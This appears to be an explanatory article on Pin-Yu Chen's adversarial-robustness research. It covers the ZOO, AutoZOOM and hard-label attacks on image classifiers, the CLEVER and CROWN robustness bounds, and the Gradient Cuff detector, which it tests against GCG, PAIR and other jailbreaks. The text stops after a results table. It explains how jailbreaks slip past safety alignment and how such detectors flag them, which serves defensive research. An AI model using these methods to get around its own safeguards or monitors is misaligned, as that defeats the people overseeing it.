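# Pin-Yu Chen's research on adversarial robustness and language model safety at IBM

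## Chen's research programme and the ZOO attack on image classifiers

Pin-Yu Chen is a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He studies adversarial machine learning, or how neural networks fail when someone deliberately manipulates them. He received his PhD in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of Michigan in 2016. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's page *Pin-Yu Chen*, he is also chief scientist of the AI research collaboration between IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) and leads projects at the MIT-IBM lab. Chen's own publication list, on *Pin-Yu Chen's Webpage*, begins in 2011 with a model of how malware spreads through social networks and includes 275 conference papers as of 2026. It also includes a 2022 book, *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning*, which he wrote with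 Cho-Jui Hsieh, a co-author on much of the early work.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, typically a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice. To find the right noise, an attacker wants the gradient, which gives how fast the model's output rises or falls as each pixel value changes. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and can compute the gradient exactly by back-propagation, which is also used to train the network. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and is the harder test because a defence that stops only uninformed attackers protects very little.

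Safety alignment is training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make an aligned model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, can weaken the alignment. Nearly all of Chen's work on these problems is joint, and other people often led it. In the record *Pin-Yu Chen* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, Xiaomeng Hu is listed first on the paper about the jailbreak detector Gradient Cuff, and Xiangyu Qi is listed first on the best known of the fine-tuning studies.

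The change of subject shows in AdvML-Frontiers, a workshop series that Chen has helped to organise. The first edition was held at the machine-learning conference ICML in Baltimore on 22 July 2022. AdvML-Frontiers' page *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) lists the organisers as Sijia Liu, Chen, Dongxiao Zhu, Eric Wong, Kathrin Grosse, Hima Lakkaraju and Sanmi Koyejo, and its long list of topics has no entry for language models. A year later, ICML's programme for the second edition still consisted largely of work on classifiers, but it included a talk by Qi and colleagues on jailbreaking aligned language models with doctored images, and posters on attacking models through their prompts. The third edition was held at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. AdvML-Frontiers' *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) gives its main theme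 as large multimodal models, which handle both images and text. Six of the seven original organisers remained, and NeurIPS's *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* also lists Yao Qin, Baharan Mirzasoleiman, Yuguang Yao and Yihua Zhang.

### How ZOO works

In 2017 one of the strongest attacks on image classifiers, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, needed white-box access. Attackers without such access usually trained a substitute model on the target's answers, attacked the substitute, and hoped that the same images would fool the target. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked the target directly. Chen and Huan Zhang, an IBM intern from the University of California, Davis, are equal first authors. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values and never its true gradient. The attack assumes that the attacker can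 submit any image, as often as they like, and see the confidence score for every class.

The starting point is Carlini and Wagner's own objective. Let $x_0$ be the original image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let $x$ be the altered image, and let $t$ be the class the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the valid image $x$ that minimises

$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x,t).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two images, which keeps the change small. The second is a penalty that stays positive as long as some other class beats $t$, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner compute $f$ from the logits, the raw numbers a network produces just before it turns them into probabilities. A black-box attacker never sees those, so Chen and colleagues rewrote the penalty in terms of the confidence scores $F(x)$:

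$$f(x,t)=\max\{\max_{i\neq t}\log F(x)_i-\log F(x)_t,\ -\kappa\}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is an optional safety margin, which they set to zero. For an untargeted attack, where any wrong classification counts as success, the penalty instead compares the original class's score with the highest score among the other classes.

A well-trained classifier often puts almost all its confidence on one class, and the raw scores of the others then hardly move. Chen and colleagues present the logarithm as a way to reduce that dominance while keeping the classes in order. The difference between two classes' log scores is exactly the difference between their logits, because the softmax function, the usual last step of a classifier, exponentiates each logit and divides by a common total, which cancels in the subtraction. So an attacker who can read the scores at full precision has the same penalty as the white-box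 attacker, and lacks only its gradient.

ZOO fills that gap with a zeroth-order gradient estimate: an approximate gradient computed from differences between a function's values at nearby points. (Gradient Cuff later applies the same device to a language model's refusals.) The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount $h$ and queries the model, then lowers it by $h$ from the original and queries again. The slope is approximately

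$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h},$$

where $h$ changes that one coordinate only. Chen and colleagues used $h = 0.0001$. Suppose the penalty comes out as 1.30004 after the upward nudge and 1.29996 after the downward one. The difference is 0.00008, and dividing by 0.0002 gives a slope of 0.4. Raising this pixel value makes the penalty worse, so the attack should lower it.

The example also shows that the scores must be precise. If the model's owner rounded them so coarsely that both penalties came out as 1.300, the estimate would be zero. Some smaller errors do no harm. Chen and colleagues point out that an older white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), works with only the sign of each slope.

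Once it has the slope for a pixel value, ZOO updates that value using ADAM, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. ADAM keeps two running averages for each pixel value, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares, and sets the step size by dividing the first by the square root of the second. ZOO picks the pixel values at random and calculates a separate update for each. In practice it processes 128 at a time to make good use of the graphics processor, which takes 256 queries per iteration. The team also tried Newton's method, which uses an estimate of the curvature as well as the slope, and found that ADAM was usually faster and left less distortion.

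### Making the attack affordable

The plain version of the attack is impractical on a large model. Inception-v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. At two queries per number, a full gradient takes 536,406 evaluations. Chen and colleagues put one evaluation at tens of milliseconds. Even at ten milliseconds each, running them one after another would take about an hour and a half for a single step, and the attack may need hundreds of steps. Updating coordinates in batches of 128 lets the attack start changing the image sooner, but it still has just as many coordinates to cover.

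The main remedy is to search a smaller space. The attacker designs the noise on a coarse grid of 32 by 32 points in three colours, then enlarges it to the full image size by ordinary image interpolation. That leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust, and a full gradient takes 6,144 queries. But for some images, no noise this coarse will succeed.

ZOO uses a hierarchical search that starts on the 32-by-32 grid and moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 when progress stalls, keeping the noise it has already found. The finer grids have too many coordinates to sample uniformly, so ZOO adds importance sampling. It divides the image into 8-by-8 regions, measures how much the pixels in each have changed so far, and picks pixels more often where the changes are large. As a result, most queries go to the main object in the picture and few go to the corners.

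### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. For the two small ones they ran 200 untargeted attacks and 900 targeted ones, and none of the speed-ups was necessary. These are the success rates, with ZOO in its ADAM version:

| Attack | MNIST untargeted | MNIST targeted | CIFAR10 untargeted | CIFAR10 targeted | ImageNet untargeted |
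|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Carlini-Wagner) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% | 88.9% |
| Substitute model, FGSM | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% | not run |
| Substitute model, Carlini-Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% | not run |

An attack can succeed more easily if it is allowed to change the image more, so the size of the change matters as well as the success rate. On the small datasets, ZOO also came close to the white-box attack on this measure. For untargeted attacks, the average distance from the original image was 1.50 for ZOO and 1.48 for the white-box attack on MNIST, and 0.20 and 0.18 on CIFAR10. ZOO was slower, taking 3.4 minutes per untargeted CIFAR10 attack compared with 0.2 minutes for the white-box attack.

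ZOO's advantage over the substitute models is widest for targeted attacks, where the noise has to push the image into one particular class and small differences between substitute and target matter most. The team gave the substitutes the target's own architecture, an advantage a real attacker might lack. But they trained them from only 150 initial images, and they compared success, distortion and time but not the number of queries. The comparison shows that direct estimation beats a lightly trained substitute, but leaves open how a more thoroughly trained one would have done. For ImageNet, the team judged training a substitute impractical and did not try it.

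The ImageNet figure comes from 150 images, each attacked for at most 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. At 256 queries per iteration, that is at most 384,000 queries per image, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take in the original space. The average distortion was about three times that of the white-box attack (1.20 against 0.37), but Chen and colleagues describe the altered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

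Chen and his colleagues report only one targeted attack on ImageNet. They deliberately chose a hard case, a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make Inception-v3 label it "grand piano", to which the model gave a probability of 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and the whole run took about 260 minutes. By the end, the probability of "bagel" had fallen from 97% to about 0.6%, and that of "grand piano" was just above it. The attack failed without hierarchical search and needed 17,403 iterations without importance sampling. The direct evidence for these two refinements therefore comes from a single image.

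All these targets were undefended networks that the researchers ran on their own machines. ZOO would be harder to use against a commercial service because it needs a confidence score for every class, which many services do not show, and hundreds of thousands of queries, which cost money and which an operator might well notice.

### Fewer queries, and less to see

Chen worked on both problems the following year. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, where Chun-Chen Tu, Paishun Ting and Chen are equal first authors, went after the query count. They stopped measuring pixels one by one. AutoZOOM picks a random direction $u$ that changes all the coordinates at once and estimates

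$$g = b\cdot\frac{f(x+\beta u)-f(x)}{\beta}\cdot u,$$

with $\beta$ a small step and $b$ a scaling factor. The fraction is the slope along $u$, and multiplying by $u$ turns it into a step for the whole image. This takes two queries where ZOO spends 256, and if the attacker wants a better estimate they can average over several directions.

A single random direction gives a very rough estimate of the gradient. Tu and colleagues' theorem bounds the expected squared error at about four times the squared length of the true gradient. This bound is so loose that the case for the method has to rest on the experiments. They accept rough estimates until they find an adversarial example, and only then average over more directions and reduce the distortion. They search a reduced space, as ZOO does, and generate the noise with either simple image resizing or an autoencoder, a network trained to compress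 images and rebuild them.

They ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, a broader test of ZOO than the bagel. ZOO succeeded on 76% of them and needed an average of 2.2 million queries to reach its first success. AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 and needed an average of 13,525. AutoZOOM's first successes were about three times as distorted as ZOO's, but it still needed far fewer queries to get below the same distortion limit, 14,915 compared with ZOO's 2.3 million.

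The autoencoder in AutoZOOM's name contributed little to this reduction in queries, since plain resizing needed 14,229, and Tu and colleagues recommend resizing for practical tests. The smaller search space cannot explain the reduction either, because their version of ZOO used the same one. Most of the reduction must come from the random directions. The small space is still necessary, because without it AutoZOOM could not complete its ImageNet attacks within 200,000 queries.

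On the small datasets, AutoZOOM's reduction in queries depends somewhat on the baseline. The largest reported reduction for MNIST, 98.6%, compares AutoZOOM's fastest configuration with ZOO's slowest. When both use the same initial penalty weight, the mean falls from 13,325 queries to 510, or about 96%.

AutoZOOM still needs the classifier's confidence scores. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), led by Minhao Cheng and Thong Le of UC Davis with Chen as third author, removed that requirement. It addresses the "hard-label" setting, in which the attacker sees only the label of the top class. ZOO's estimation method fails in this setting because changing one pixel by 0.0001 almost never changes the label, so almost every estimated slope is zero.

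Cheng and colleagues solved this by minimising a different quantity, the distance $g(\theta)$ one has to travel from the original image in direction $\theta$ before the label changes. This distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, even though the label changes abruptly. The attacker finds it by bisection. If the label is still right at distance 2.00 and wrong at 2.02, the attacker tries 2.01, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Zeroth-order estimation then works on $g$ as it did on the penalty, averaging over 20 random directions at every step, and the search turns towards directions in which the boundary is close. Cheng and colleagues also proved that the method converges when the boundary is smooth enough. The only earlier attack of this kind, a random walk along the boundary, had no such guarantee.

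They say their attack needs three to four times fewer queries than that random walk. Their MNIST results come close to this: their attack reached an average distance of 1.05 after 51,683 queries, while the random walk reached 1.11 after 143,357. On ImageNet the advantage is smaller, with a distance of 4.7 for their attack and 6.0 for the random walk after roughly 125,000 queries each. In targeted attacks on CIFAR10, the random walk ended up slightly ahead. The new attack removed the need for scores but used about as many queries as ZOO. Because it never uses the classifier's gradient, it also works on boosted decision trees, which have none, and it found small adversarial changes that fooled them within about 30,000 queries.

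The bisection accounts for much of the query count because every slope estimate has to repeat it. *Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids most of these queries by checking only whether a slight turn brings the boundary nearer. This takes one query, which tests whether the image at the known distance in the new direction is misclassified. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, returned to using a substitute model, which ZOO had discarded, to guide a label-only search. They report about five times the success rate of competing methods, with the clearest gains at limits of 100 and 250 queries. In December 2025, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* offered another way to speed up the search over directions.

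## The CLEVER score and certified bounds on robustness

An attack can show that a model is fragile but not that it is robust. If ZOO fools a classifier by moving an image a distance of 0.20, the smallest harmful change is at most 0.20, and a better attack may find one at 0.05. Every successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful change. A safety guarantee needs a lower bound, a distance within which no change can alter the answer. If this distance is proved, it is called a certified bound. A robustness score only estimates how well a model resists manipulation.

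*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which estimates the lower bound without running any attack. Tsui-Wei Weng of MIT and Huan Zhang are equal first authors, and Chen is third.

### From a margin to a distance

Suppose a classifier gives class $i$ the score $f_i(x)$, and class $c$ comes top for the original image $x_0$. The margin over a rival class $j$ is $f_c(x)-f_j(x)$, and the rival can win only once this margin has fallen to zero. How far the image must move before that happens depends on how fast the margin can fall. The local Lipschitz constant $L_j$ is the steepest rate at which the margin changes anywhere within a distance $R$ of the image. Moving the image a distance $d$ can cut the margin by at most $L_j d$, so no change smaller than the margin divided by $L_j$ can succeed. Taking the most dangerous rival gives

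$$\min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j},\ R\right\}.$$

With a margin of 2 and a constant of 4, the answer cannot change within a distance of 0.5. If another rival has a margin of 3 but a constant of 10, the safe distance drops to 0.3, so the runner-up class does not always determine the safe distance. The distance is capped at $R$ because $L_j$ covers only the region searched.

This guarantee is a theorem, provided that $L_j$ is at least as large as the true constant. If the true constant is 4 but is estimated as 2, a margin of 2 gives a distance of 1.0 when only 0.5 is safe. The constant is hard to find. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that it equals the largest gradient norm (the length of the gradient) anywhere in the region, as long as the region is convex, like a ball. They also prove that the constant of a chain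 of functions is at most the product of the separate constants. Multiplying the constants of the layers therefore gives a safe value for any network, but it is usually too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each multiply to 59,049, and a margin of 2 then guarantees a distance of only about 0.00003.

### Estimating the constant

CLEVER replaces this product with sampling. The evaluator picks 1,024 random points in the ball around the image, computes the gradient of the margin at each by back-propagation, and keeps the largest gradient norm. Repeating this 500 times gives 500 maxima. The largest of them will usually fall short of the true maximum, so Weng and colleagues extrapolate using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in repeated samples. Its central theorem is that such maxima, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three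 families of distribution, one of which, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and takes its upper end as $L_j$.

The goodness-of-fit test that Weng and colleagues used did not reject the curve for at least 93% of the images in every setting. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the test looks at the whole set of maxima and the score depends only on where the curve ends. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Weng and colleagues show in their appendix that with one hidden layer of such units, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. The maxima then have no limiting curve of the kind the theorem describes, so the fit is at best an approximation.

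They compared the score with the distances that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed. These are the averages for three ImageNet classifiers, with 100 test images and a randomly chosen target class for each:

| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score | Images whose score exceeds the attack's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
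| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

On average, the score is below the distance the attack needed, as a lower bound should be, but not extremely far below. When Weng and colleagues measured a change by the largest alteration to any single pixel value, the scores were about a fifth or less of the distance the attacks needed. They suggest that a wide gap may mean a stronger attack exists but hasn't been found. It may equally mean that the estimate is too low.

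The last column is more troubling. If an attack has already changed the answer at a distance of 0.4, a score of 0.5 for that image is wrong as a lower bound. Weng and colleagues say that on Inception-v3 the score and the attack distance differ only slightly in such cases. On some of the small networks they differ a lot. For a simple CIFAR10 network attacked towards its runner-up class, the average score was 0.599, while the attack needed only 0.262.

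The results for defended networks were also mixed. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier copy produced, raised the untargeted score on CIFAR10 from 0.072 to 0.130 and the attack's distance from 0.195 to 0.285. Bounded ReLU, which caps the output of each unit, lowered both measures on CIFAR10. On MNIST it raised the score from 0.721 to 0.833 but lowered the attack's distance from 1.500 to 1.337, so the two measures give opposite results on whether this defence helps.

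A batch of 1,024 samples took 8.9 seconds on Inception-v3, so the full 500 batches take about 74 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave about the same score. At the time, exact verification could handle only very small networks, so computing a score for an ImageNet model in minutes was an advance in scale.

### Goodfellow's objection

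The main criticism came within months from Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, who had helped to start the study of adversarial examples. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) wrote, "Unfortunately, an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His argument is based on gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients uninformative without making the model robust.

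His example takes any fragile classifier and puts a staircase in front of it, a function that rounds every pixel value up to the next of $c$ levels:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, the staircase function leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged, so the combined model is as easy to fool as before. But the function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands exactly on one, so every sampled gradient is zero. The estimated constant is then also zero, and CLEVER gives this fragile model the highest possible score, the cap $R$.

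Goodfellow anticipates the objection that CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant, by replacing each jump with a very steep, very narrow ramp. The function now has an enormous Lipschitz constant, so the formula applied correctly would give a tiny safe distance. The error comes from the sampling, because if the ramps are narrow enough, half a million random points will probably miss them all, and a curve fitted to the zero gradients at those points cannot show how steep the ramps are.

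Goodfellow adds that something similar can happen by accident, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and a unit deep in a network can saturate until its gradient rounds to exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded that these concerns "can be safely eliminated" for three reasons. CLEVER works on the logits, so saturation in the final softmax does not affect it. It samples widely around the image, so it should reach beyond small regions where the gradient is misleading. And if a known layer blocks the gradient, the evaluator can replace it with a differentiable one on the backward pass. The image still goes through the staircase on the forward pass, but back-propagation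 treats the staircase as if it leaves the image unchanged, which is nearly true.

They tried the substitution on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that block gradients. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 when they cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the model's score, which is the right result and a good answer to the staircase as Goodfellow first presented it.

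The substitution works only if the evaluator knows about the masking layer and has a reasonable replacement for it. Weng and colleagues accept this, and describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for a network's own designers. Using logits helps with saturation in the final layer but not in earlier units, which was Goodfellow's example. The reply also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, because sampling will still miss a steep region that occupies a tiny share of the ball. Goodfellow was right on the central point. CLEVER is useful for comparing models whose workings are known, but a high score is not a reason to trust a model.

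The same paper introduces a second-order version for networks whose outputs are smooth enough to have a curvature. It uses the exact gradient at the image itself and samples only the curvature around it. If $\gamma$ is the margin, $b$ the gradient norm at the image and $a$ the largest curvature in the ball, the safe distance is

$$\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a},$$

again up to a cap at $R$. On a small CIFAR10 network the new score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was random. Since $a$ comes from sampling and curve-fitting, the second-order score is an estimate too.

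### CROWN and bounds that are proved

Several of the same people were meanwhile working on real certificates of robustness. Zhang, Weng and colleagues, with Chen as third author, presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN encloses every unit in the network between two straight lines that hold for all the inputs under consideration, and it uses no sampling.

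If the input $z$ to a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between -1 and 3, the unit's output is 0 at one end and 3 at the other, with a bend at zero. The straight line joining the two ends, $0.75(z+1)$, is an upper bound on the output. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper, here 0.75, which leaves an area of 3 between the two. CROWN sets the slope separately for each unit. Here it uses a slope of 1 because most of the range is positive, which reduces the area to 2.

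CROWN then carries the bounds back through the network from the output to the input. Suppose the margin is $7-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Because the ReLU is subtracted, its upper line gives a lower bound on the margin, $7-1.5(z+1)=5.5-1.5z$. If $z=1+2x$, with the input $x$ between -1 and 1, this bound becomes $4-3x$, which is always at least 1, so the answer cannot change. In a deep network, CROWN repeats the replacement at every layer, using the lower line for units that raise the margin and the upper line for those that lower it, until the bound is a linear function of the input. An exact formula gives the minimum of that function over a ball. The evaluator enlarges or shrinks the ball to find the largest radius at which this minimum is still positive.

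Every step is an inequality that holds for all inputs in the ball, so the bound accounts for even hidden steep regions. The method would also handle Goodfellow's staircase, whose output always lies between the lines $x$ and $x+1/c$. Rounding error remains a concern, since verifiers usually run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The bounds can also be loose. Each pair of lines introduces some slack, which accumulates over the layers, and the certified distance can be far smaller than any perturbation with which an attack succeeds.

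Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. For ReLU networks, it certified larger distances than Fast-Lin with a similar amount of computation. It also handled curved activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, which Fast-Lin could not. CNN-Cert, led by Akhilan Boopathy of MIT with Chen as a co-author, extended the approach to convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. It used their repetitive structure to run up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin and 11 times faster than CROWN, with similar or better bounds.

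CROWN's best-known descendant is α,β-CROWN, a tool that a team led by Huan Zhang developed without Chen. The α part tunes the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the final bound. The β part lets the verifier split a unit into cases. If $z$ lies between -1 and 0, the ReLU's output is exactly 0, and if it lies between 0 and 3, the output is exactly $z$, so neither case needs an approximation. The number of cases can double with every unit split, so the method chooses the splits that help most. The tool won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

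### Scores for generative models

Chen's later work in this area, led by Zaitang Li of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, went back to quick scores. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, have a generative model produce images, run each through the classifier once, and average the quantity

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\cdot\max\{\text{confidence in the right class}-\text{highest other confidence},\ 0\}.$$

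GREAT Score uses CLEVER's formula with a fixed constant, so nothing has to be estimated. Averaging a classifier's confidences over standard Gaussian noise limits how fast the margin between two classes can change to $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80. Dividing by this limit is the same as multiplying by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$. But the limit applies to the noise-averaged classifier, and GREAT Score uses the ordinary one.

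Li and colleagues call the result a certified lower bound on the average distance needed to fool the model. Their theorem does not limit how steeply the classifier's output can change, so it cannot hold for every classifier. A model that gives the right class a probability of 99% and the next class 1% would score 1.23 on any image, however close the image is to the decision boundary. In the CLEVER experiments, an average change of 0.195 was enough to fool an undefended CIFAR10 network.

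GREAT Score does better at ranking models. On 17 CIFAR10 classifiers, all with some robustness to attack, its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the ranking on RobustBench, a public benchmark. The correlation rose to 0.90 after Li and colleagues tuned the outputs to match the results of an attack. Computing the score took as little as 1/2,000 of the time needed to run AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard set of attacks.

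Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, applied the formula to chatbots that accept images. A separate classifier estimates how likely each reply is to be toxic, and the margin is the probability of "non-toxic" minus that of "toxic". For images, the scores ranked three open models in the same order as an attack did. MiniGPT-4 scored 0.58 and gave toxic replies to 42% of attacks, InstructBLIP 0.51 and 50%, and LLaVA 0.24 and 58%. Three models is a small sample, and the attack does not test the claimed certificate, because it could alter every pixel value by up to 16/255. On a 224-by-224 colour image, those changes can add up to a distance of about 24, far outside a radius of 0.58.

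Text raises a further difficulty because a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that, for this reason, certificates built on Gaussian noise do not carry over to discrete tokens. Li and colleagues instead use an encoder to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and their guarantee covers small changes to those numbers. They do not translate the size of those changes into a number of words that an attacker may change.

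The GRE Score applies the idea to text-only language models. It generates variations on a set of prompts and measures the margin in refusal scores instead of toxicity. (Gradient Cuff uses a related quantity, the refusal loss, to screen individual prompts.) NeurIPS listed a version of *GRE Score* in 2024, and the work appeared in the *Findings* of the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. *GRE Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2026) tested eight language models on five dimensions of trustworthiness. Its ranking agreed with that of TrustLLM, an attack-based benchmark, and took between an eighth and a fifth of the time. Larger models did not always do better, and all eight did worse on robustness and privacy than on the other dimensions.

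Li and colleagues describe the framework as a "textual robustness certificate". If it follows the construction of Retention Score, the guarantee covers small movements in an encoder's space and is subject to the same doubt about the fixed constant. In that case, the GRE Score is best treated as a fast way to rank models. Someone writing a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to the original request and can put a page of role-play in front of it.

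## Detecting jailbreak prompts with Gradient Cuff and related defences

A robustness score rates a whole model, but a chatbot operator has to judge each prompt as it arrives. In *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, Chen (2025) treats this decision as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical procedure for choosing between two explanations of some data. The null hypothesis is that the prompt is legitimate, and the alternative is that it is an attempt to get past the model's safeguards. The operator computes a number from the prompt and rejects the prompt if that number crosses a threshold. Chen uses the term "computational safety" for all safety problems that fit this form. His other examples include whether an image is AI-generated, whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, and whether an update has damaged a model's safety alignment.

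Chen argues that developers don't need to build guardrails from scratch, because the new problems have older counterparts. He compares jailbreaks to adversarial examples, malicious training instructions to data poisoning, and alignment to getting a model to behave well on unfamiliar data. The comparison is loose for jailbreaks, where the older methods are easier to reuse than the guarantees, since bounds like CROWN's cover only small changes to an input.

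He concedes that the hypotheses are hard to define. A radar engineer can write down how the signal behaves with and without an aircraft, but whether a prompt is malicious depends on context, and usually nobody can define it in clear mathematical terms. A judge, either a simple rule such as a keyword search or another AI model, therefore has to substitute for the ground truth. Chen notes that rules miss context and can be manipulated, while AI judges have their own biases, and he leaves improving judges outside his paper. That is a large omission, because a detector's measured error rates are only as reliable as the judge's labels.

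### How Gradient Cuff works

Gradient Cuff is the most developed jailbreak test of this kind from Chen's group. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a malicious prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. They define the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse. Despite the name, it is high when the model rarely refuses. To estimate it, the detector samples $N$ responses to the prompt $x$ and computes

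$$f(x)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is a refusal and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten responses comply, the refusal loss is 0.7. The first step rejects any prompt with a refusal loss below 0.5, one that the model itself refuses more often than not.

A good jailbreak passes this step easily. The second step relies on a difference that Hu and colleagues found when they perturbed prompts slightly. The refusal loss stayed close to 1 for ordinary requests, but for jailbreaks it started high and fell quickly, as if the attacker had found a narrow spot where the safeguards fail. They observed this in prompts from GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of apparent nonsense to a request.

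The detector makes these small changes to the prompt's embedding, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens (words or pieces of words). It draws a random direction $u_i$, adds the same small vector $\mu u_i$ to every token, and samples $N$ new responses. After doing this for $P$ directions, it forms a zeroth-order gradient estimate, as ZOO does for images:

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{f(x\oplus\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i,$$

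where $\oplus$ means adding the vector to every token. Suppose the refusal loss falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in one direction with a step of $\mu=0.02$. The slope is $-0.2/0.02=-10$, and this direction contributes $-10u_i$ to the sum. The detector rejects the prompt if the length of $g$, the gradient norm, exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, the operator runs the detector on harmless prompts and chooses how many it may refuse. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 5%, the two steps together may refuse up to 50. If the first step refuses 12, the operator sets the threshold so that the second refuses at most 38 more. Hu and colleagues used $N=P=10$, which requires ten responses for the first step and 100 for the second, or up to 110 in all.

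Gradient Cuff reports thresholds of about 429 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 131 for Vicuna-7B. Both models represent a token with 4,096 numbers, and random directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles, so their contributions hardly cancel. Averaging over the ten directions, which fits the reported values, gives a largest possible norm of about 1,013. A prompt reaches this maximum when the model always answers the original and always refuses the perturbed copies, as happened with the median GCG prompt against LLaMA-2.

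Vicuna's threshold is low enough that chance can affect which prompts are caught. The refusal loss is estimated from only ten responses, so the estimate varies between batches even when the true value is constant. For a prompt that the model refuses 30% of the time, this variation alone would typically produce a gradient norm of about 200. Some of the prompts that the second step catches on Vicuna may therefore be ones the model sometimes refuses, even though the refusal loss around them isn't steep. Catching these prompts is still useful, but it is weaker evidence for the idea behind the method.

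### How much it catches

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and disguised them with six kinds of attack. Three of these, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, automatically rewrite a request into fluent text. The others were GCG, Base64 encoding and translation into other languages. The researchers compared Gradient Cuff with five other defences. The perplexity filter rejects improbable text, SmoothLLM combines the answers to randomly garbled copies of a prompt, and Erase-Check deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains. LLaMA-Guard is a trained safety classifier, and SafeDecoding steers the model's output with a fine-tuned copy of the model.

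| Defence | LLaMA-2: attacks refused | LLaMA-2: harmless prompts refused | Vicuna: attacks refused | Vicuna: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Gradient Cuff, first step only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 73.2% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Erase-Check | 86.5% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 86.2% |
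| LLaMA-Guard | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 95.5% | 8.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% |

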